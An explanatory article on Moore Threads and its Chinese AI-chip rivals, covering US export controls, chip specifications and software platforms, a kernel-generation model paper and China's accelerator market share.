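# Moore Threads among Chinese AI chipmakers: Huawei Ascend, Cambricon, Biren and MetaX

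## The five companies and the US export rules that apply to them

Moore Threads is a Chinese company that designs and sells graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, for computer graphics and artificial intelligence. Zhang Jianzhong, who used to run Nvidia's business in China, founded the company in Beijing in 2020. It competes for Chinese customers that Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, is losing because of US export controls and the Chinese government's pressure on companies to buy domestic products. Its rivals for those customers include Huawei, with its Ascend chips, and the specialist designers Cambricon, Biren and MetaX.

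### What an AI accelerator is, and what its designer has to buy

An AI accelerator is a data-centre processor for training AI models (building them from data) and for inference (running the finished models to answer requests). Most modern AI models consist of large tables of numbers, and a computer using one spends most of its time multiplying those tables together. An ordinary central processor handles a few calculations at a time, while an accelerator handles thousands in parallel. Training a large model usually takes a cluster, a group of accelerators that work on one job over a fast network.

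GPUs were originally designed for video game graphics. Their many small cores were meant to compute the colour of each point on a screen, but programmers can use them for almost any calculation that splits into parallel parts, including AI. Non-GPU accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's chips, have no graphics functions and use more of their area for circuits that multiply tables of numbers. That can make them more efficient at common AI tasks, but less flexible. Moore Threads instead makes what it calls a "full-function GPU", a single design for graphics, AI, simulation and video.

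An AI chip company needs manufacturing, memory and software as well as a chip design. Advanced factories cost many billions of dollars, so most designers send their plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is the leading one in China. An accelerator for large models also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to avoid idle time. Programmers wrote most AI software first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so every rival has to offer a substitute and persuade customers to switch. Moore Threads' substitute is MUSA, and Huawei's is CANN.

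### The companies

Zhang Jianzhong, a former global vice-president of Nvidia and general manager of its Chinese branch, founded Moore Threads with Zhang Yubo in October 2020. Investors included Shenzhen Capital Group, Sequoia Capital China and the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. In March 2022 the company announced its first products, a graphics card for desktop computers and another for servers. Its shares have traded in Shanghai since December 2025.

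Huawei is far larger and older than the other four. Ren Zhengfei founded it in Shenzhen in 1987, and it describes itself as wholly owned by its employees. It mainly sells telecommunications equipment and consumer electronics. Ascend is a product line of its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, and Huawei uses the chips in its own servers and cloud services.

Cambricon grew out of a project that the Chinese Academy of Sciences started in 2008, with 10 million yuan, to develop a brain-inspired processor. The brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi turned the project into a company in March 2016. Chen Yunji soon returned to academic work, and Chen Tianshi is chairman and chief executive. The state owns part of the company. Huawei, an important early customer, used Cambricon's AI circuits in its phones until it switched to HiSilicon's designs in 2018. Cambricon now sells mainly to data centres.

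Biren and MetaX are Shanghai companies that design GPUs mainly for data centres. Zhang Wen, a former president of the AI software company SenseTime, founded Biren in 2019. Chen Weiliang founded MetaX in 2020 with colleagues from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs. Biren's shares trade in Hong Kong and MetaX's in Shanghai.

### Controls on the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts these companies through the Export Administration Regulations. Some of its controls apply to any buyer of a sufficiently powerful chip, and others apply to anything a particular customer wants to buy.

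The controls on powerful chips date from October 2022, when BIS began to require a licence for sending China any chip that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its products with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on computing power, which it measures as "total processing performance":

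Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in each operation

Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The threshold is 4,800, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A chip that scores as low as 1,600 is also covered if its "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without that second test, a designer could order several small chips, each scoring below 4,800, and join them in one package. DigiTimes described the density threshold as aimed at this technique, known as chiplets, which Chinese companies were keen to develop. The revised thresholds covered the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and its successor, the H100. They took effect on 16 November 2023, according to the National Law Review, and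 kept the earlier licence requirement for the whole of China.

These rules limit what Nvidia can sell. They also apply to Chinese designers, because a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to its designer in Shanghai is an export to China.

### What an Entity List entry forbids

The Entity List names companies and other bodies that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added Moore Threads and Biren on 17 October 2023. The rule covered 13 legal entities, including three Moore Threads companies (in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai) and seven with Biren in their names. BIS said it listed them because they develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It did not accuse either company of a particular sale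 to the armed forces, so a change of customers would not remove the stated reason for the listing.

Once a company is listed, anyone supplying it with an item subject to the US regulations needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications for Moore Threads and Biren with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers all such items, including ordinary components, test equipment and American chip-design software. It does not stop the company from designing chips or selling them in China, and Americans may still buy from it. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, can add a company to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

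The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad by foreign companies, such as TSMC's chips in Taiwan. It covers an item if certain American technology or software was used to make it, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Every advanced foundry uses American machines, so in practice its chips meet the test. The Entity List entries for Moore Threads and Biren carry a "footnote 4" designation, which applies this rule to them. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to supply Moore Threads with any processor, however weak, and BIS refuses such licences by default. The same applies to memory from South Korea.

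| Company | Position on the Entity List | Stated ground | Reach to foreign-made chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Listed May 2019 | US criminal charges of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice | Yes, under a rule of 2020 written for Huawei |
| Cambricon | Listed December 2022 | A major AI chip company with close ties to government bodies that support the Chinese military | Yes, footnote 4 |
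| Moore Threads | Listed 17 October 2023 | Development of advanced computing chips | Yes, footnote 4 |
| Biren | Listed 17 October 2023 | Development of advanced computing chips | Yes, footnote 4 |
| MetaX | Not among the 13 names of October 2023 | None | Only through the controls on powerful chips |

MetaX was not in the 2023 rule that added its two closest competitors, although it was already designing the same kind of product. BIS can add a company at any time without advance notice, so MetaX's absence from that rule does not establish its status in December 2026.

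In May 2025 BIS also warned Huawei's customers that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them in breach of the export controls. BIS named Ascend models, but the same reasoning applies to any Chinese accelerator above the performance thresholds whose maker lacked a required licence. The risk of US enforcement is small for data centres in China but greater for buyers elsewhere, which makes exporting harder for all five companies.

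### What an unlisted company keeps

A designer that is not on the Entity List can still order from TSMC if its chip stays within the performance limits. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX had submitted designs for less powerful processors to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with the new limits. Moore Threads and Biren could not have done the same because they are on the Entity List, and listed companies need a licence regardless of the chip's performance. An unlisted company can also buy American design software and components that need no licence for China in general.

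This advantage is real but limited. The chips that MetaX could order from TSMC were necessarily weaker than the products its customers most wanted. BIS has also controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China since December 2024. An unlisted designer with an ambitious accelerator is therefore pushed towards the same Chinese suppliers as its listed competitors and must compete with them for SMIC's limited capacity.

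The advantage shrank further because BIS stopped relying on designers' own statements about their chips. As Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* recounted in August 2026, TSMC had made processors for the Chinese company Sophgo, and these turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company and says millions of the chips reached Huawei.

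In January 2025 BIS responded with a foundry due-diligence rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or a packaging company wants to export a logic chip from an advanced process (16 or 14 nanometres and below), it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) listed three ways to overcome the presumption:

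- The designer is one that BIS has "approved" or "authorized", and it attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), and verifies the number of transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and verifies the number of transistors.

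The basic limit for the two transistor counts is 30 billion. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, has about 54 billion, so the limit allowed a modest accelerator but not a leading one. A transistor limit is also practical because a foundry can check the count itself, whereas assessing performance depends partly on what the designer discloses.

The two transistor routes were the useful ones for a Chinese designer without an Entity List entry, until BIS closed them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. According to 이 (2026), in the South Korean *Electronic Times* article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate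 parent has its headquarters in China. The same now applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in South-East Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts that each stay below the transistor limit.

That leaves approval or authorization by BIS. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has kept authorized status for only 180 days after applying to become an approved designer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The US government is unlikely to include a Chinese AI chipmaker on a list of designers it trusts. So a company such as MetaX, which is not on the Entity List, would now need a licence for almost any processor made with an advanced TSMC process, including a deliberately weakened one. Being off the Entity List still helps it mostly in getting access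 to older manufacturing processes, software and components.

### Rules still in motion

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear how firmly BIS would apply the foundry rule. In May 2025 BIS set aside a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Tom's Hardware, however, reported that the Trump administration had announced that month that it would not enforce the foundry rule. In a letter of August 2026, Moolenaar complained of "ambiguity" over whether TSMC could ship unpackaged chips to unapproved designers outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributed some of the confusion to elements of the Diffusion Rule that had restated or reinforced earlier guidance. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, tightens the foundry presumption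 and, as Morrison Foerster noted, keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

The new rule may also help all five companies by making it harder for Chinese AI developers to keep renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, a small cluster by current standards. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media. Developers who lose access abroad will have more reason to buy Chinese accelerators, if the manufacturers can supply them.

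In September 2025 BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November, after negotiations with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, the restrictions on Moore Threads do not automatically apply to a subsidiary that is not itself on the list, although a supplier still needs a licence if the listed parent is a party to the deal. If the suspension lapses, the restrictions on Moore Threads, Biren, Cambricon and Huawei will extend to their subsidiaries.

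## Chips and software: what specifications and tests show

Moore Threads' main data-centre chip, the MTT S5000, does arithmetic about as fast as Huawei's newest Ascend chips and about half as fast as an Nvidia chip from 2022. Its memory is a bigger weakness than its arithmetic. Its software is harder to judge because most test results come from Moore Threads.

### Specifications

Chip makers quote speed in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of calculations a second. The figure depends on the number format, which can be 16 bits long (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Halving the length roughly doubles the speed. Shorter numbers are less precise but save memory. The market research firm TrendForce noted that a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

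| Chip | Speed at FP8 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | Up to 1 PFLOPS (format inferred) | 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.78 TB/s | Architecture from 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 PFLOPS (roadmap) | 112 GB (roadmap: 128 GB) | 1.6 TB/s (roadmap) | 2 TB/s (roadmap) | Early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.92 PFLOPS (roadmap: 1) | 96 GB (roadmap: 144 GB) | 4 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s (roadmap: 2) | Planned for late 2026 |
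| Nvidia H100 | About 2 PFLOPS | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 2022 |

The S5000's figures come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *摩尔线程宣布完成Kimi K3适配* (2026), which doesn't give the number format for the speed. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S5000*, lists neither peak speed nor memory size. The speed can be roughly checked against the company's white paper, *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (August 2026), which estimates that a server with eight S5000s could earn 646,000 yuan a month, or 161,500 yuan per PFLOPS. That implies 4 PFLOPS per server, or 0.5 per card. This speed and IT之家's are consistent if the higher one is for FP8 and the lower one is for FP16.

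Huawei's products fall somewhat short of the roadmap it announced in September 2025, which Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* summarised. Huawei now advertises a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips with 96 GB of memory per chip and a total of 58.8 PFLOPS at FP8, or 0.92 per chip. The Atlas 350, a card with the 950PR, has 112 GB and runs at 1.56 PFLOPS at FP4, compared with 2 in the roadmap. Huawei says this is 2.87 times the speed of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator with 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4* pointed out that nobody can check this comparison because the H20 has no FP4 circuits.

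Cambricon's Siyuan 590, from 2023, is an older and slower chip. TrendForce's *China’s GPU Trio Rise as NVIDIA Retreats* cites a press estimate that it has about 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100. If the estimate refers to arithmetic speed, that is about 0.25 PFLOPS at FP16, half the S5000's speed. The next model, the Siyuan 690, was expected to rival the H100, according to the same article. MetaX said in June 2026 that it had begun volume sales of a new GPU, the C600, according to *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Chi, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

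Huawei plans to double its chips' speed with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028, and to raise memory bandwidth to 14.4 TB/s. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia is improving too and has access to denser manufacturing. Nvidia's B300 is already nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at FP4.

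### Why peak speed is a poor guide

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose that a model has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and stores them at FP8. It occupies 70 GB, so it fits on one S5000 or one 950DT. For a single user, the time to read it once sets the maximum speed:

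- **S5000:** 70 GB ÷ 1,600 GB/s = 44 milliseconds, or at most 23 tokens a second
- **950DT:** 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds, or at most 57 tokens a second

The arithmetic takes far less time. The model needs about two calculations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which either chip could finish in about 0.15 milliseconds at peak speed. The S5000's arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and the 950DT would generate text 2.5 times as fast despite its slightly lower peak speed.

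Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But each conversation also needs its own "KV cache", a store of intermediate results that saves the chip from reprocessing all the earlier text. Moore Threads' white paper gives its size as:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × tokens × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

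Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At one byte per number, a conversation of 64,000 tokens needs about 10.5 GB. The S5000 has 10 GB left after loading the model, so it could not hold one such conversation. The 950DT has 26 GB left and could hold two. Real services spread a model over many chips, but the S5000 still runs out of memory sooner.

Arithmetic speed is the limit when a chip reads a user's prompt, a stage called prefill, because it can process thousands of tokens together each time it reads the parameters. A 64,000-token prompt would take either chip at least nine seconds at peak speed. Huawei has designed its range around the different demands of prefill and text generation. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is mainly for prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory for generating text. Epoch AI notes that both use the same computing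 die.

The S5000 has the same memory bandwidth as the 950PR, and Moore Threads proposes a similar role for it. Its white paper recommends S5000s for prefill and an unnamed GPU with high memory bandwidth for generation. A diagram labels the unnamed GPU as a CUDA device, so it is probably made by Nvidia, whose hardware Moore Threads hopes to replace.

In the company's tests, a server with eight S5000s handled 95,920 prompt tokens a second on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The prompts were 64,000 tokens long, and the median wait for the first word of the answer was under six seconds. But 90 per cent of each prompt was already cached, so the server processed only about 9,600 new tokens a second. The test also used S5000s for both stages, so it did not measure the mixed system. Moore Threads said in October 2026 that a mixed system was handling live traffic for a leading model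 developer and was better value than advanced foreign hardware (杨, 2026, *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*).

### One design for graphics and AI

Moore Threads began with graphics architectures, and Sudi (2021) and Chunxiao (2022) were mainly for graphics cards. Quyuan (2023) and Pinghu (2024) are mainly for AI, and the S5000 is based on Pinghu. Moore Threads' older *MTT S4000* data-centre card supports standard graphics interfaces such as DirectX and Vulkan, so customers can use it for cloud gaming and rendering as well as AI. The S5000 can decode 160 high-definition video streams at once and supports FP64, a 64-bit number format that many scientific simulations need.

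Graphics functions take up chip area and need drivers that require a lot of engineering work. Ascend chips avoid both demands because their engines are matrix, vector and scalar units for AI, as Peddie describes in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*. Even so, the S5000 and the 950DT have almost the same FP16 speed, at about 0.5 PFLOPS each. This doesn't show that including graphics has no drawbacks, because the chips may differ in area, power use and manufacturing process.

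This flexibility widens the range of customers. A robotics company, for instance, can simulate a physical environment, render it and train a model in it on the same hardware. JD Cloud plans a large cluster of Moore Threads GPUs and intends to use it partly for robotics. Flexibility also matters within AI, because new models often use operations that a chip's designers did not expect. For this reason, Huawei has made the 950 more like a GPU, able to run many small threads in parallel and fetch data in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512.

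Moore Threads will build two separate chips on its next architecture, Huagang, according to Jiemian's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance*. Huashan will be for AI training and inference, and Lushan for graphics. The company can still share design work and software between them, but it seems to have accepted that one chip cannot be the best choice for both markets.

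### Ways round CUDA

Most AI developers write in the PyTorch framework and rarely deal with the chip directly. PyTorch passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. Nvidia and its users have spent many years tuning kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A competitor has to supply equivalents for the common operations, and someone has to write more whenever a new model needs them.

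Moore Threads relies on translating code written for Nvidia's CUDA. Its own platform, MUSA, closely resembles CUDA, and a tool called MUSIFY converts CUDA source code into MUSA code. Moore Threads says this reduces weeks of work to hours. Changing the names of functions and commands is easier than making the translated code run fast. If a programmer arranged a kernel around the memory sizes and matrix circuits of a particular Nvidia chip, the translated version may give correct answers but run slowly. Developers have to retune such kernels and rewrite any parts that use Nvidia's low-level instructions.

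MetaX offers a programming interface similar to CUDA's, so developers can recompile much of their code without translating it first. They still have to tune it for MetaX's hardware, and MetaX has to keep up with Nvidia's changes to CUDA.

Huawei's CANN and Cambricon's BANG are separate platforms from CUDA. Developers who use only standard PyTorch operations may need to change little, but those with their own kernels have to rewrite them for a different kind of processor. A separate platform can make full use of the chip's design, but it means more work for customers. Huawei seems to have decided that this is too much work. It has developed a more CUDA-like version, CANN Next. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* gives this version as one reason for Chinese buyers' interest in the 950PR.

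New models require work on any of these platforms. On 28 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and an unusual structure, and Moore Threads announced support for it the same day. According to IT之家, Moore Threads' engineers had to adapt the core operations, cache management and communication between chips. They used Triton, a higher-level language for kernels, to write a correct version of the new attention mechanism, which they could tune later. They also had to convert the parameters during loading, because Moonshot had published the model in a 4-bit format and the S5000's smallest floating-point format has 8 bits.

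Moore Threads also announced full support for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in February 2026 (TechNode, *Moore Threads completes full adaptation of Qwen3.5 model*, 2026). It says it has offered same-day support for DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax models, and Cambricon says it has adapted its software to the same model families. These announcements show that the models run, which matters to customers, but give little indication of how fast. Official support in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, is stronger evidence that the platform is maturing, because it makes MUSA part of software that customers already use.

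### Training AI models to write MUSA code

Moore Threads is also trying to automate kernel writing. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper the company's AI team published in June, describes how the team trained two models to turn PyTorch operations into CUDA or MUSA kernels. The team started with Alibaba's open models Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B and used 512 S5000 cards in 64 servers.

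They first trained the models on example kernels, explanations of GPU programming, and errors with their corrections. Then they had the models write several kernels for each task and trained them further on a varied selection of the correct ones. Keeping only the best answer had made the models repeat a few templates.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from its score. A program called MooreEval compiled each kernel, ran it on random inputs and compared the results with PyTorch's. A kernel scored −1 if it failed to run, got every result wrong or called a ready-made PyTorch operation instead of doing the work itself. It scored between −0.5 and 0 if only some results were right, and at least 1 if all were right, with a bonus for speed. Later in training, the models could read the error messages and try up to three times. To keep them from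 relying on later attempts, the team based 75 per cent of the main reward on the first attempt and 25 per cent on the best one.

The test was KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to whole models, and each model made eight attempts at every task. For the MUSA version, the team replaced the CUDA instructions in the tasks and compared its models with two general-purpose Chinese ones:

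| Model | Tasks with at least one correct attempt | Correct attempts | Attempts over 10% faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusaCoder-27B | 92.4% | 81.7% | 12.5% |
| MusaCoder-27B before reinforcement learning | 79.6% | 63.5% | 5.2% |
| MusaCoder-9B | 84.4% | 72.3% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.0% | 56.9% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 88.0% | 66.4% | 6.9% |

On the original CUDA version, MusaCoder-27B solved 93.2 per cent of tasks, against 87.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.2 per cent for the Qwen model it started from. Its code ran faster than PyTorch's in 15 per cent of attempts, against 11.8 per cent for Claude. The smaller model's speed result is uncertain because the paper's text gives 12.6 per cent, which would put it ahead of Claude, but its table gives 5.4 per cent.

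The project is good evidence that S5000s can handle a complicated training process, including reinforcement learning, with standard open-source software. It is weaker evidence that they can handle large-scale training, because adapting an already trained 27-billion-parameter model takes far less computing than training a leading model from scratch. The scores measure kernel quality, not cluster speed.

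Cheng and colleagues write that training data for platforms other than CUDA remains limited. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nevertheless solved almost as many MUSA tasks as the specialised model, and more than the 83.2 per cent it solved in CUDA. The MUSA and CUDA versions of the tasks are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that MUSA is similar enough to CUDA for models to apply what they learned from CUDA code. The shortage of training data seems to matter more for reliability and speed. Even MusaCoder-27B rarely beat PyTorch's existing kernels. Translation was not fully dependable either, and the team compiled and tested the examples that MUSIFY had converted and discarded any that failed.

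### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has the strongest published evidence for large-scale training. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by researchers at China Telecom and Huawei, describes a family of models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, trained from start to finish on Ascend chips. They report that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, on clusters of thousands. This took substantial engineering, including checking the numerical accuracy of individual operations, merging operations to save time and rescheduling communication between chips. But DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI.

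Moore Threads says a cluster of 10,000 S5000s ran at 60 per cent of the chips' peak speed when training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and at 40 per cent with a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's design activates only part of the network for each token, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. The company also reports that over the first 30,000 training steps, the DeepSeek model's error rate stayed within 0.6 per cent of that on a cluster of foreign chips. This suggests that the S5000 calculates accurately enough for large-scale training, but 30,000 steps may be only part of a full run. In December 2026 the company announced that a customer had switched on a cluster of 20,000 S5000s, mainly for training, according to 钛媒体's *摩尔线程：面向大模型训练的20000卡全功能GPU产品交付*.

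The company's comparisons with Nvidia are hard to interpret because it refers only to "leading international flagship products". A footnote gives the specifications of three unnamed chips, which match the H100, H20 and A100. Moore Threads says the S5000 processes long prompts 2.5 times as fast as a foreign flagship. That would be remarkable if the flagship were the H100, but not if it were the H20, which has less than a third of the S5000's arithmetic speed. The company also says the S5000 reaches 74 per cent of a flagship's training performance. If that flagship is the H100, the S5000 would have to use its peak speed about one and a half times as efficiently as the H100 does.

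Moore Threads also tested DeepSeek's R1 model with SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that makes software for running AI models. It reports that 48 S5000s running SiliconFlow's software generated at least 1,000 tokens a second per card, with an average of at most 100 milliseconds between tokens. At 100 milliseconds per token, each user gets about 10 tokens a second, so a card would be serving around 100 users at once.

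None of these results comes from an independent laboratory that ran the same model on the S5000, its Chinese rivals and a named Nvidia chip. Customers' choices offer partial evidence of how the chips compare. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market, but that in July 2026 customers still favoured Nvidia for the most demanding work.

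### The claim of 800,000 developers

Moore Threads said in August 2026 that MUSA supported more than 800,000 developers, according to Chi. Developers help a platform by finding faults, writing kernels and making it more attractive to others. But the figure does not separate people who regularly write MUSA code from those who have registered an account, taken a course or used PyTorch on a Moore Threads chip. The company's own researchers have complained that training data is scarce, which suggests that relatively few developers are publishing MUSA kernels. Counts of active users and of outside contributions to MUSA's code would better measure its progress against CUDA.

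## Market share and finances: what shipment counts and company accounts show

Moore Threads probably accounted for between 1 and 3 per cent of China's AI accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026. Its sales overtook MetaX's in 2026 but are still about a third of Cambricon's. It made a small profit in the first nine months of the year, but its operations used 3.3 billion yuan in cash, nearly all of it tied up in inventory, advance payments to suppliers and bills that customers had not yet paid.

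### IDC's shipment count

The market research firm IDC estimates that suppliers shipped 2.008 million data-centre accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026). The table combines that total with the shares in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and IDC's 2025 figures from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Each 2026 figure marked "about" is the rounded share multiplied by the total.

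| Supplier | Units, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Units, first half of 2026 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 256,000 | 6% | About 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon, AMD and all others | About 500,000 | 13% | About 440,000 | 22% |
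| Total | About 4 million | 100% | 2.008 million | 100% |

Hygon, a Chinese processor company, had 3 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026, or about 60,000 units. AMD shipped 160,000 in 2025.

The six-month total is almost exactly half the total for 2025, so the market did not grow in units. Chinese suppliers gained at Nvidia's expense. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent from a year earlier, which implies it shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025 and 1 million in the second. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 and therefore about 500,000 in the second, so most of its year-on-year increase had happened by the end of 2025.

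The group of smaller suppliers that includes Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Hygon and AMD shipped nearly as many accelerators in six months as in all of 2025. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

The research firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 66 per cent in 2024 and forecast a fall to 8 per cent in 2026, according to Nikkei Asia's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*. IDC's count suggests a much slower decline. Li's report in July 2026 that Chinese chips had passed half of the market is consistent with IDC's figures, because the five largest Chinese suppliers had 47 per cent between them and the smaller ones would take the total past 50.

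### A ceiling for Moore Threads

Press accounts of IDC's report give no figure for Moore Threads, but the totals set a limit. IDC classes 1.016 million of the accelerators as non-GPU, more than half for the first time. The rest are GPUs:

- All GPUs: 2,008,000 − 1,016,000 = 992,000
- Without Nvidia's: 992,000 − 678,000 = 314,000
- Without Hygon's: 314,000 − 60,000 = about 254,000

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, AMD and other GPU suppliers therefore shipped about 250,000 accelerators between them, or an eighth of the market.

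This assumes that IDC counts Hygon's accelerators as GPUs, which is uncertain. According to 虎嗅, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon account for about 95 per cent of non-GPU shipments, but their individual shares add up to only 88 per cent. Adding Hygon brings the total to 94 per cent, so IDC may class Hygon's chips as non-GPU. The limit for the remaining GPU suppliers would then be 314,000.

Moore Threads' figure is probably much lower. The press accounts list Chinese suppliers in order of size, ending with Hygon at 3 per cent. If they left out no company larger than Hygon, Moore Threads shipped at most about 70,000 accelerators.

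Revenue suggests an even lower number. Cambricon's first-half revenue was 5.996 billion yuan, according to Chi, or about 60,000 yuan for each accelerator in IDC's count. At that price, Moore Threads' revenue of 1.736 billion yuan would correspond to 29,000 accelerators, or 1.4 per cent of the market. At half the price, it would correspond to 58,000, or 2.9 per cent. Moore Threads also earns money from graphics cards and the other equipment in its clusters, which would reduce both estimates.

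### What a count of units hides

IDC counts units, so a cheap accelerator counts as much as an expensive one. Enflame, another Shanghai chip designer, sold 64,900 accelerator cards and modules in 2025 for 856 million yuan, or about 13,200 yuan each, according to 每日经济新闻's *国产AI芯片企业燧原科技登陆科创板，上市首日高开188.37%* (2026). Cambricon's revenue that year was 6.497 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *China GPU Race Intensifies*, or about 56,000 yuan for each of its 116,000 units. Enflame sold more than half as many units as Cambricon, but its revenue from them was about an eighth of Cambricon's.

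The count also does not measure computing power. 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026) points out that IDC does not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 per cent, or whether they include its powerful B200 and B300 chips. Nvidia supplied far more than a third of the new computing power if it shipped mostly B300s, but may have supplied less than a third if it shipped mostly the much weaker H20s. Because the count covers only shipments to China, it also excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

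### The stock market listings

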